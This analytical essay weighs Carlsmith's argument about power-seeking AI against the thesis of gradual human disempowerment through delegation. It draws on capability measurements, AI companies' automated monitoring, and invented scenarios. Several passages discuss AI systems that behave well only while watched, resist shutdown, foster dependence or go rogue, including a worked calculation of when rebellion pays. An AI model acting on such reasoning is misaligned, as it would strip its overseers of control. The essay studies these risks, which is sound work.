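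Unlike payroll data, the study records both sides of the interaction. In most of the troubling conversations, the user initiated the delegation, repeatedly asking what to do or who was right, and rarely pushed back. Claude more often distorted reality by agreeing too warmly with what users already believed than by making things up. These patterns look like willing delegation to an AI that flattered its users, but the grading scheme had no category for an AI trying to gain influence. A conversation in which Claude encouraged dependence for its own ends would therefore have received the same grade as the others.

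### Writing and opinion

The cultural part of the thesis is about ideas that spread without people, and nobody has a good measure of that. Experimenters have instead measured how writing with AI affects people's own words and views. *Who's in Charge?* cites several such experiments. In one, *Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, as did their answers to a survey afterwards.

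The survey result matters most because it shows that some of the assistant's slant stayed with the writers after they had finished. Slanted text alone would be expected whenever people accept a slanted assistant's suggestions. The experiment therefore measures influence over opinion directly, although only on one subject and in one sitting. It can't be used to distinguish delegation from power-seeking, because the researchers chose the slant. If anything, it shows influence passing from the writer to the human who, for now, configures the assistant.

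A second experiment tested whether AI makes people's writing more alike. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, 2024) compared essays that people wrote alone, with a basic language model, and with a model tuned on human feedback. Essays written with the tuned model resembled one another more, while the basic model had no such effect. The added similarity came from the sentences the model supplied, and what people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. The finding is milder than it first sounds because the change was in the finished text and not in the writers. The cultural effect would be larger if people wrote less and less of the text themselves.

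### Official functions

There are examples of delegation in the state but hardly any measurements of it. Members of the UK's House of Commons appear to be using AI to write their speeches. As evidence, *Who's in Charge?* cites a 2025 article in the online *Pimlico Journal* that looked at sudden jumps in the use of particular wording in the official record of debates. These jumps are only indirect evidence of AI use. A member who reads out a speech written by ChatGPT has delegated the writing, and perhaps some of the thinking, but still decides how to vote.

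In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system prescribes medicines, with physicians reviewing its prescriptions less closely as the pilot moves through its stages. Most cases of delegation are hard to date because people gradually stop checking and nobody records it. In Utah the reduction in checking is planned, so outsiders can follow how much of the job people still do. The pilot documents the transfer of a function but not yet a loss of influence, because the state can end it and patients can see a doctor instead.

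Officials approved the arrangement, so it appears to be willing delegation. The staged review is a sensible way to catch an AI system that prescribes badly. It would be worse at catching one with hidden aims, because a system that was careful only while physicians were watching would pass the early stages as easily as one that was always careful.

### Measuring influence itself

To measure influence over an institution, a researcher has to find cases in which people wanted something and work out whether they got it because they wanted it. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to do this for the US government in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), comparing 1,779 proposed policy changes with opinion polls from the time. After allowing for the views of wealthy people and organised interest groups, they found that the preferences of average citizens had almost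 no effect on what the government did. Critics replied that average and wealthy Americans want the same thing on most issues, which makes it very hard to tell whose wishes the government is following.

Researchers could repeat this exercise as governments adopt AI, but the results would be hard to use as evidence for the thesis. If Gilens and Page are right, ordinary Americans had little independent influence over policy decades before ChatGPT, so the measure has little room to fall. If their critics are right, the method cannot reliably measure influence. The method is also slow, since the study's policy proposals spanned about 20 years and AI systems could take over a lot of government work much faster than that.

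A proposed Gradual Disempowerment Index would have the further problem of combining the economy, culture and the state into one score. The thesis needs trouble in one domain to spread to the others, and an average could hide whether they move together. Suppose labour's share of income fell sharply in some country over ten years, while its government became no less responsive to voters and taxed the automated companies to support them. An average would show a moderate loss of influence, but the separate figures would be good evidence against the thesis.

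Even a perfect index of human influence would fall in the same way whether people had given their influence away or AI systems had taken it. Telling these apart requires evidence about how each handover happened. In the electrical grid case, an investigator would want to know what information the managers had when they handed another decision to the system, and whether the system had honestly compared its record with the engineers'. That evidence would be in the system's logs and the minutes of company meetings, which labour-market surveys don't collect.

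## Premises 1 and 2: capable systems and reasons to use them

A system that follows every instruction and shuts down when asked can still be an APS system. Advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness describe what a system can do and how it does it, so a system can have all three whatever its objectives are. An obedient program that ran the electrical grid better than any engineer, using a good model of the world beyond the grid, would qualify. The pure delegation case is therefore compatible with premise 1, that people will be able to build such systems affordably by 2070, and with premise 2, that they will have strong incentives to do so. The difficulties concern which systems people would delegate to and what exactly people have an incentive to do.

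### How close premise 1 is to being true

In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. Companies now sell models that plan and carry out long tasks. These models learned about the world from huge amounts of text, a method Carlsmith had described as ill-suited to limiting what a system understands about its own situation. A current model can probably explain about as well as most people what would happen if it tried to prevent its own shutdown. Strategic awareness, as Carlsmith defines it, also requires the system to use that knowledge when it plans, which is harder to check.

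Advanced capability is easier to measure, at least in software and AI research. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would bring the horizon to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

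Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 per cent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent over the same months. The mix of tasks changed, so some of this improvement may come from researchers learning what to hand over. Results also depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models.

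*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) emphasises this difference. It calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data. Errors in METR's estimates of how long people take can't explain a gap this large. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a large systematic error of this kind would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and that the doubling time hardly changed under any variation of the analysis. A more likely explanation is that METR's longest horizons come from tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, and a lot of real work has neither. METR also tried tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America,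 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

How far this satisfies premise 1 depends on how strictly one reads "outperform the best humans". Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation, who were not necessarily the best in the world. Carlsmith also wanted a system that could more or less fully automate the work. But he required this only for *some* set of tasks that bring real power, and only by 2070. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle either. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, and that top users spent $23,000 a day. Premise 1 is already close to true, and the 65 per cent Carlsmith gave it in 2021 now looks too low.

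The pure delegation case requires AI to be capable across a wider range of tasks than Carlsmith's argument does. A few systems that excel at hacking or persuasion would be enough for his argument, because a system seeking power could use those skills to gain whatever else it needed. For human influence to end through delegation alone, AI has to be good enough and cheap enough that people hand over nearly everything. This is close to a stricter threshold that Carlsmith mentioned but considered unnecessary for his argument, at which machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. The weak results on judgement tasks matter more for the delegation case, since people would have to keep doing the work that AI does badly.

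### Reasons to build and reasons to adopt

Carlsmith gave three reasons to expect people to build planners with a broad understanding of the world rather than more limited systems. He put the most weight on usefulness. Running a company or designing an experiment requires working out which actions will lead to the desired result, often in situations too new for trial and error. This is the hardest part of the job, and someone else would have to do it if the system couldn't.

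His second reason is that a planner may be the cheapest system to build, even for jobs that don't need one. When there is little data on a particular task, developers may do best to train a general agent that learns new tasks quickly. Carlsmith compared this to making tables. If flammable wood is the cheapest material, carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. The third reason is that planning could emerge unintentionally, for example in a program that developers trained only to predict text.

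Kulveit and colleagues start with employers' reasons to use AI, which include competition between firms, the ease of copying software, and a gap in regulation. A company that employs a person has to comply with minimum-wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions, but it faces few equivalent costs when an AI system does the same job. The regulatory gap favors any machine that can do the work, so a company saves the same contributions whether it replaces a clerk with an AI system that plans strategically or with a program that sorts forms.

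The two sets of reasons overlap most on competition. Carlsmith noted that people could check an automated organisation by keeping some of its sub-tasks, including oversight. But he also thought it plausible that there would be "efficiency pressures towards more and more complete automation", because slower and less sophisticated humans would hold the system back. This is very nearly the economic part of the 2025 thesis, which appeared four years later. He added in a footnote that if a person's contribution doesn't meaningfully constrain what the whole system does, it may make no difference whether a person or a machine supplies it. An engineer who approves all the grid system's proposals because she can no longer judge them would be making that kind of contribution.

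Carlsmith illustrates the pull towards using AI with a thought experiment about chimpanzees. Scientists engineer chimps that are much cleverer than people, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for solving small problems. It becomes obvious that the chimps could also design vaccines, cure cancer and work out winning military strategies. Then a pandemic starts, and somebody will want to ask the chimps for a vaccine because they could produce one quickly. Somebody else will want their help to win a Senate race or make a billion dollars. People who refuse to use the chimps lose their elections and fall behind their competitors.

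In Carlsmith's version, the chimps do not care about being helpful and would seize power in some circumstances, for example if it got them more food. Such circumstances become more likely as people rely on the chimps in more and more ways. Carlsmith used the story to explain why people might deploy AI systems they suspect are dangerous, but the first half of the story does not depend on the chimps' motives. If the chimps were perfectly loyal, people would have the same reasons to consult them about the pandemic and the election, and one fewer reason to hold back. That half of the story describes delegation well, and it supports the pure delegation case at least as well as it supports Carlsmith's own.

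### Delegation to systems that do not plan

Carlsmith took seriously the possibility that APS systems would turn out to be unimportant. Translating a document or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require strategic awareness, and perhaps most valuable work will be like that. Specialised machines are often better at their job than general ones. Fear of power-seeking might also push companies towards simpler systems. He wrote that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if APS systems had no special advantage at the tasks people want done.

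A program that has no idea what power is will not plan to get any, which should comfort somebody worried about AI seizing power but offers much less comfort about delegation. Suppose that instead of a single planner, the grid company buys separate programs to forecast demand, find faults, set prices and schedule repairs. Each does its job better than the staff did, and after 20 years the company has no staff who do these jobs. It then depends on the programs about as much as it would have depended on a single planner. If the whole economy went the same way, premise 2 could be false, and the outcome would then add nothing to Carlsmith's total.

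Kulveit and colleagues mention that people have already delegated some choices to narrow algorithms that recommend products, trade shares and manage logistics. These algorithms considerably influence what people see and buy, but most fall well short of Carlsmith's definition.

His discussion of modular systems includes an automated chief executive whose designers deliberately built an APS system from programs that were not planners. He thought the same could happen unintentionally, through complicated interactions between the parts. If the grid company's four programs pass their results to one another and together pursue reliable supply at low cost, using a broad enough model of the world, the combination could count as one APS system, which premise 2 would cover.

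This works better for a company than for an economy. A company has something like an objective, and one can often predict its behavior by asking what would serve that objective. It is much less clear that thousands of automated companies trading with one another are jointly pursuing anything. Carlsmith uses the concept because it helps predict behavior, and it would lose most of that value if it treated all these companies as a single planner. A future run by many narrow systems with no overall plan remains outside premise 2.

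That future looks less likely than it did in 2021, when general-purpose agents barely existed. Demand for them is now strong. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, reported by The Rundown AI, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. There is a mismatch, but the market seems to be moving towards the kind of system that premise 2 describes.

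### Building a system and giving it authority

The other mismatch would remain even if every AI system were an APS system. A hospital can have excellent reasons to buy a program that diagnoses patients and equally good reasons to require a doctor to sign every diagnosis. The doctor may catch errors, and a court will want to know who was responsible. It is also common for people to give real authority to crude systems. A bank that automatically rejects everyone below a certain credit score has delegated a decision to a formula that a clerk could work out on paper.

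Carlsmith's full wording of premise 2 is about incentives to "build and deploy", which narrows the difference somewhat. He used "deployment" to mean the point at which a system leaves the laboratory and gains real-world influence, even if only through people following its instructions. He acknowledged that this is sometimes a long process of many separate decisions to give a system a little more influence, but for simplicity he treated it as a single event, like a product launch. This simplification is reasonable if the danger is that a system will misuse whatever position it gets. In the pure delegation case, however, the danger comes entirely from the long process. An incentive to launch the grid system in its first year doesn't explain why, ten years later, the company lets it overrule the last engineer.

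AI companies are a good place to look for the difference, because they use the most capable systems and publish figures on how they use them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published the same month, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and Claude did none of the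 measured work with full autonomy. In one example, it diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to put it into use.

So far, these companies have handed over much more work than authority. As the amount of work grows, it may become hard to hand over one without the other. In October, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If a researcher needed an hour and a half to review each of those workdays properly, the reviewing would take more than eight hours a day. The researcher could use fewer agents, review less carefully or have another AI system do the reviewing. Using fewer agents would give up much of their benefit, and either of the other options would hand over some authority. So when checking work takes a large fraction of the time that doing it would, an incentive to use AI becomes an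 incentive to delegate decisions to it.

Anthropic already relies on automated reviewers. One system checks its agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site. Another reviews what the agents have done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. This is probably the only practical way to supervise so many actions, and people still decide what the monitors look for. But a person sees about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, and an automated system selects them.

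## Premise 3: whether well-aligned systems could still displace people

An automated reviewer that honestly flags every bad action it finds does what its designers want, but it has still taken over part of somebody's job. That fits premises 1 and 2 well enough. Premise 3 is the first to require that something be wrong with the AI systems themselves. Carlsmith claims that it will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look worth deploying. In the pure delegation case, human influence ends even though every system is practically PS-aligned.

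This doesn't necessarily make premise 3 false. The premise compares how hard two kinds of system are to build, and people might succeed in building aligned systems even if doing so is very hard, perhaps by refusing to deploy anything until they had. Premise 3 would then be true, and premise 4, that some deployed systems seek power, would be false. It is more natural to imagine that alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and Carlsmith thought premise 3 more likely false than true. In either case, one of the premises is false, so the outcome adds nothing to his total.

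If alignment proved easy, Carlsmith would have much less to worry about, but Kulveit and colleagues would have about as much as before, and possibly more. Carlsmith points out that a system that doesn't behave as intended is often less useful, so solving alignment would remove one of the best reasons people have for not delegating to AI.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

Carlsmith distinguishes the broad problem of "making AI go well", which means ensuring that AI's effect on the world is good and fair, or at least not catastrophic, from the narrower problem of getting AI systems to behave as their designers intend. He leaves most of the broad problem outside his report. Alignment, as he uses the term, is part of the narrower problem, and an aligned system need not share its designer's values. A house-cleaning robot or an automated financial manager does not need to know its user's political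 views, and a system could be fully aligned if it shut down, or asked somebody, whenever it met a situation its designers had not planned for.

In one footnote, he applies this definition to Bob, who wants as many paperclips as possible and builds Fred, which wants the same. Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as it keeps trying to make paperclips, even if its efforts reduce the number of paperclips or kill Bob. Alignment of this kind doesn't guarantee a good result for the designer, let alone anybody else.

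Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "aligned" to economies, cultures and states as well as to AI systems, though they don't claim that existing societies are just or satisfy everyone. They argue that even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, society might not do what its people wanted, because society can drift away from human interests while each system successfully follows its local instructions.

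AI systems that are each aligned with their owners can still fail people collectively, because the owners want incompatible things. Many owners are also organisations, whose goals may be only loosely connected to what any person wants. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Leggett (2021) that where regulation is weak, a company can be legally obliged to harm people if this serves its shareholders. An AI system perfectly aligned with such a company would help it do that harm more efficiently.

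### Three obedient assistants

Suppose much of a country's economy already runs on AI, and three organisations there each use an AI assistant. An association of automated companies tells its lobbying assistant to get rid of rules that slow its members down, using only lawful methods and true statements. The tax agency tells its assistant to collect the sum parliament has voted for, with as little staff time and as few disputes as possible. A newspaper tells its assistant to recommend accurate stories that subscribers will read to the end.

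At first, taxes on wages bring in 60 of every 100 pounds the state needs, and taxes on companies bring in 40. As the companies automate, their profits grow, and after a few years they pay 55 pounds for every 100 the state needs. The tax agency's assistant finds that the state could now reach its target without taxing the lower-paid half of workers, who together pay only 15 of every 100 pounds needed and file millions of small returns. Officials check the figures, and both parliament and the workers agree to the change.

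The lobbying assistant then correctly tells the finance ministry that a rule requiring a person to approve large contracts is expensive, and that some companies will move abroad if it stays. The ministry has heard this before, but these companies now provide more than half of the state's income, so it proposes to repeal the rule. The newspaper's assistant has years of data showing that hardly anybody finishes a story about contract approval, so it recommends a short item on an inside page. The editor has seen the same data and agrees. The repeal passes with little notice. The companies let their approval staff go, total wages fall a little, and the following year the tax agency's assistant finds that even fewer workers are worth taxing.

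After 20 rounds of this, the state might get nearly all its income from automated companies and have rules that suit them, without its citizens ever having read a false story about it. Every assistant did as it was told and would have stopped if asked. The lobbying assistant did seek influence, but for its employers and on their instructions. Carlsmith lists manipulating politics and increasing people's reliance on AI as possible forms of power-seeking, but he only counts them when they are unintended, so all three assistants are practically PS-aligned.

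The example is invented, but Kulveit and colleagues describe the links in it. They argue that the channels through which economies, states and cultures influence one another work whether or not they serve human values, so an industry can use them to weaken the restraints on it. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes.

It did so with human lobbyists, so the objection that the story has little to do with AI is partly right. Obedient human staff could have taken every one of these steps, and the cycle continues because companies need fewer workers. But a human lobbyist, tax official or editor is also a citizen. They pay tax on their wages, may dislike where things are heading, and can stall or call a friend at another newspaper. Replacing them with an assistant that only does its own job removes this check, and a more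 narrowly obedient assistant removes it more completely.

People in the example are still far from losing all influence. Voters could restore the rule if they noticed it was gone, and a good assistant might warn them, though whether well-aligned systems would do so in practice is a separate question. To test premise 3, the example only has to show that the drift can happen even when AI systems are obedient.

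### One owner or many

Critch and Krueger classify delegation by the number of human stakeholders and then the number of AI systems. In single/single delegation, one stakeholder delegates to one system, and in multi/multi delegation, many stakeholders delegate to many systems. A company or agency can count as a single stakeholder if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person, so the newspaper and its assistant are an example of single/single delegation.

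They think successful delegation depends on people being able to understand what a system will do, instruct it, and regain control when understanding and instruction fail. The editor can do all of this with her own assistant, but nobody can do it with the three assistants combined, because nobody delegated anything to the combination.

In footnote 52 of his report, Carlsmith places his own argument within this framework's single/single and multi/single delegation, because he is concerned with aligning AI systems with the intentions of one designer or one set of designers. He notes that Critch wants the focus to be on multi/multi delegation. Carlsmith disagrees and says he would feel "substantially better about the situation" if single/single alignment were solved, but he says he won't argue the point.

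That is very little text for such an important disagreement. The statement is also weaker than it may look, since someone can feel substantially better and still be quite worried. Critch and Krueger themselves describe a case that would support him. Once people had powerful systems that did what they were told, they could perhaps coordinate the use of those systems through ordinary means such as treaties and technical standards. For example, in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned CFC production, only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Engineers also developed and agreed on the internet's basic protocols without any formal hierarchy.

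Critch and Krueger support the pessimistic view with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted and made the American stock market plunge. They don't try to settle which view is right, but recommend preparing for the worse outcome.

Neither precedent is much like the three assistants. CFCs were an identifiable group of chemicals that did measurable damage, so governments knew what to ban. The flash crash was over in less than an hour, and everyone could see that something had gone wrong. A slow change in who pays taxes and what newspapers cover gives people no such signal, so the success with CFCs is less reassuring here.

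Critch argued his side at more length in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It contains early versions of the production web story. In each, automated companies come to trade mostly with one another, and humanity dies out. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies until countries with looser rules start to attract their business.

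Critch argues that competitive pressure to produce drives the process, whichever company or AI system takes each step. He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Correcting or shutting down a single AI system might likewise do little to stop the process.

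Critch chose the endings of his three stories, so the fact that they end the same way is not evidence that the ending is hard to avoid. But the post helps show how little premise 3 requires of an AI system. Critch accepts that one can also explain the disaster by looking at individual agents, and he says the natural remedy would then be to give all of them strong preferences against human marginalisation and extinction. The tax agency's assistant has no view on whether people should stay influential, and Carlsmith's definition of practical PS-alignment doesn't require one. Even solving the problem one system at a time would therefore require more than practical PS-alignment.

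### Whether regret would show misalignment

In Critch's stories, training gave the companies opaque real objectives that nobody chose, so it is easy to reply that the problem was misalignment. A defender of premise 3 could say the same about the three assistants, because their owners end up living in a country they never wanted. Few people would call a financial adviser loyal if he got a client's approval for every trade but gradually led the client into poverty. Perhaps a system is misaligned if its owner would regret having used it after seeing where it led and thinking it over. On this definition, if human influence ended and people would regret that, at least some of the systems must have been misaligned.

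The idea has some support in the texts. Critch and Krueger concede that if AI caused human extinction, one might easily argue that it "did not do what humans would have wanted". Carlsmith admits that designers may have no intentions about some situations, such as how a robot should react to an asteroid impact, and suggests that in such cases it might be better to ask whether the behaviour "would be unwanted". Similarly, a newspaper editor probably has no intentions about who will be paying the country's taxes in 20 years.

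Carlsmith considered "unwanted" as a general test for misalignment, though, and rejected it because too many features of AI systems are unwanted in some sense. He might want AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft*, to play even better, make him a lot of money, or help him find love, but its failure to do so isn't misalignment. A test based on regret is also too broad, because it would count the trading system that misjudged a share price as misaligned. A defender could reply that the regret has to come from a problem with the system's objectives, but would then have to say what was wrong with the objectives of the newspaper's assistant, since the newspaper did want accurate stories that people would read.

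A bigger difficulty is that the owners may not regret their own decisions. Suppose that two rival business associations each decide whether to use a lobbying assistant, and that the following scores show how well things turn out for the first of them:

| | Rival does not use one | Rival uses one |
|---|---|---|
| First association does not use one | 3 | 1 |
| First association uses one | 4 | 2 |

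The rival faces the same choice with the same scores. Whatever one association does, the other is better off using an assistant, so both use one and score 2, though each could have scored 3 if neither had. Each will wish that neither had used an assistant, but won't regret its own choice, because abstaining alone would have left it with 1. So each assistant did well if we judge it by whether its owner regrets using it. We can call the assistants misaligned only if we ask what the two associations would have wanted jointly. With millions of owners instead of two, that becomes the question of what a whole society wants, which is the question of societal alignment.

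The defence is more persuasive as a claim about what very good AI systems would be like. An intent-aligned assistant, which has to form its own view of what the editor wants, might ask her whether she really wanted to bury the contract story. Carlsmith calls intent alignment a promising route to full alignment, but he doesn't require it.

Even under the wider definition, the three assistants don't fall under premise 3, because that premise is about systems that seek power, and people can regret using a system that never sought any. The newspaper's assistant has no reason to resist the editor and would change its recommendations as soon as she asked. Alignment would become much harder if every system had to foresee its combined effects with millions of others and work out what its owner would think of them. But this added difficulty has nothing to do with preventing power-seeking, so it gives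 no reason to believe premise 4, even though it may look like support for premise 3.

The result of the regret test also depends on who reflects, and when. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want as well as expressing it, and that many past cultures would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. After 20 years of reading what the assistant recommended, the newspaper's subscribers might regret nothing. All three assistants would then count as aligned under the regret test, although people would have no more influence than if they had minded.

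## Premise 4: whether accepting delegated power counts as seeking it

The lobbying, tax and newspaper assistants ended up with a great deal of influence over a country, though none of them tried to get it for itself. Whether such a future could make premise 4 true depends on how much an AI system must do to count as seeking power. Carlsmith's full wording of the premise requires the same behaviour to meet four conditions: the system actively tries to gain or keep power, its designers did not intend this, the cause is a problem with its objectives, and the impact is large.

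The pure delegation case seems to fail Premise 4, because every system in it follows its instructions. But some of what Carlsmith lists as power-seeking sounds much like what happens when a society hands its work to machines.

### How much effort counts as seeking

Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but isn't trying to spread. So an AI system doesn't count as seeking power just because its influence grows.

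Seeking power doesn't have to take much effort, though. Carlsmith argued that people do seek power when it is easy to get, in reply to critics who said that most people aren't very hungry for power and that intelligent machines might not be either. He pointed out that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. By that standard, an AI system that only has to accept an offer of power might be seeking it too.

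The person crossing the street differs from drifting fallout because the person crosses to get the money. In a later essay, Carlsmith describes the central case of AI power-seeking similarly, with the system seeking power as part of a plan for achieving something else. This requires strategic awareness, and the system must also care about some outcome far enough ahead for the power to be useful. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into more computers, but it wouldn't have time.

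Whether an AI system that accepts power is seeking it depends on why it accepts. Suppose a grid company offers its AI system control of the maintenance budget. If the system would have accepted any job, including one that reduced its influence, the power played no part in its decision. If it would have made excuses to avoid the less influential job, the power probably did play a part. The company couldn't distinguish these cases from the acceptance alone.

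### Power to do things and power over people

The word "power" is also ambiguous. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things, from power-over, the ability to get people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Carlsmith's definition of power, as whatever helps with many different objectives, describes power-to. One person can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, while the patients gain years in which to do what they like. But domination, Bales's term for illegitimate power over somebody, always disempowers the person dominated. Inferring "people will lose power" directly from "AI will gain power" confuses power-to with power-over.

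When the grid company hands the maintenance budget to the AI system, the system can do more, and the company can still do everything it could before because it can take the budget back. The company loses capacity later, as its engineers retire and nobody learns their jobs. Premise 4 covers only power that the system gains by seeking it, so it doesn't cover the company's loss, and people could lose far more power than any AI system tried to get.

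An AI system that people have put in charge has power over them, but this need not be domination. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players agree to this, and it makes them better at basketball, so it would be odd to say that the coach had disempowered them. The obedient grid system looks a lot like the coach, at least while things go well. On a stricter view, which Bales traces to Philip Pettit, being able to control people illegitimately is enough for domination, even if nobody uses that ability. AI systems might then dominate a society that could no longer run anything without them, even if they had never given it an order. But this domination would come from the systems' position, and premise 4 requires them to do something.

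Bales also discusses disenfranchisement, in which humanity lacks influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He defines this by its result, so the end of the pure delegation case would qualify. However, his paper is about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, and he sets aside two other possibilities. In the introduction, he says that using AI in more and more settings could make the world too complex for people to understand or meaningfully shape, which he calls a form of disempowerment worth thinking about. In his notes, he accepts that many systems with modest goals might together disenfranchise people without aiming to, but he leaves this out because modelling how so many systems interact would take a paper of its own.

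Both these possibilities are close to gradual disempowerment. Bales discusses delegation mainly as something that could help a takeover succeed. He thinks the claim that people will voluntarily hand a lot of power to goal-driven systems is one of those relevant to whether AI could acquire power.

### Evidence for a broad reading

Parts of Carlsmith's report support reading premise 4 as covering delegation. His examples of power-seeking by AI include increasing people's reliance on it, getting people to do things for it, and weakening institutions and their capacity to respond. Kulveit and colleagues describe similar changes as results of ordinary competition. Carlsmith also wrote that a system's main route to power could rely heavily on "peaceful means", such as providing valuable goods and services. If an AI system sells something useful and its customers come to depend on it, that looks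 just like delegation.

The best evidence for the broad reading is Carlsmith's reply to a comment on his 2024 notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* A reader asked him about a society that grants legal rights to AI systems, which have strange goals of their own but obey the law. People continue to thrive, while the AI systems gradually acquire most of the wealth, political power and social status.

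Carlsmith replied that he would call this a takeover and say that humans had been disempowered. He would also call the systems practically PS-misaligned if their alien goals made the future extremely low in value, even though they had cooperated throughout, but he would call them aligned if the future turned out well. On this view, watching how the systems acquired power would not be enough to tell whether they were misaligned, because that would also depend on what they later did with it.

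He had some reservations about this. In the same reply, he saw a case for reserving the term for uncooperative power-seeking and said the reader's questions were moving him toward that view. The example also differs importantly from pure delegation, because these AI systems use their wealth to pursue goals of their own, while the grid system has only the job the company gave it.

### Why the narrow reading fits better

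Carlsmith qualifies his list of examples with "where unintended" and introduces the items as things AI systems might be *trying* to do. A system that people rely on more each year because it works well hasn't necessarily tried to increase their reliance. In a footnote, he accepts that systems with good objectives will also have reasons to seek some forms of power, but says those objectives can limit which forms are acceptable. A delivery robot that asks for a bigger battery is seeking power in his sense, but this is no cause for concern.

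The remark about peaceful means doesn't support the broad reading much either. It comes at the end of a passage on weapons and widespread destruction, where Carlsmith adds that a misaligned system might not need any of them. He has already assumed that the system is misaligned and is describing how it might get its way, so it doesn't follow that any system that gains influence by selling good services is misaligned.

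Carlsmith's later writing settles most of the question. In the finished version of *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he says an AI has "gone rogue" when it does things like resisting shutdown or seeking unauthorised resources, and neither its user nor its designer intended this. He explicitly does not count voluntary transfers of power to AI as losses of control. The distinction he cares about is between power held by rogue AI and power held by anyone or anything else, including AI systems that no human controls but that have not gone rogue.

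He does think that voluntary transfers can make a loss of control easier. An AI system can sabotage a laboratory's computer security more easily if it already does most of the security work. He describes a range of scenarios that differ in how much power people gave away. At one extreme, a system escapes from a secure laboratory and then takes over. At the other, AI systems run the companies, governments, courts and armies because people put them there, and only then go rogue. Premise 4 could be true in either scenario, although in the second the systems got nearly all their power through delegation. Without the final act of going rogue, the second scenario would be close to the pure delegation case.

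Handing over power also affects whether an AI system has a reason to go rogue. Carlsmith compares a system's best rogue option with its best non-rogue one. Suppose a system cares only about how much computing power it ends up with. If it cooperates it gets 20 units, if it rebels successfully it gets 100, and if it rebels and fails it gets nothing. Rebellion gives it more on average than cooperation if the chance of success is above 20 per cent. If people then hand over so much that cooperation brings 80 units, the chance has to be above 80 per cent. But the handover may also make rebellion much more likely to succeed. Delegation could therefore make premise 4 either more or less likely, depending on which effect is larger.

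### Five cases

The table applies the first three conditions to five things an AI system, or the people who built it, might do. It leaves out impact, which could be trivial or enormous for any of the five.

| Case | Active effort to gain or keep power? | Unintended by designers? | Problem with objectives? | Misaligned power-seeking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system accepts a role people offer it | Usually not | No | No | No |
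| The system recommends more automation because it is more efficient | Sometimes | No | Possibly | No |
| The system's developer trains it for engagement, and it fosters dependence | If it plans to | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer | Sometimes |
| The system keeps a role after people tell it to leave | Yes | Almost always | Usually | Usually |
| The designers foresee that the system will displace people, and deploy it anyway | No | Arguably | No | No |

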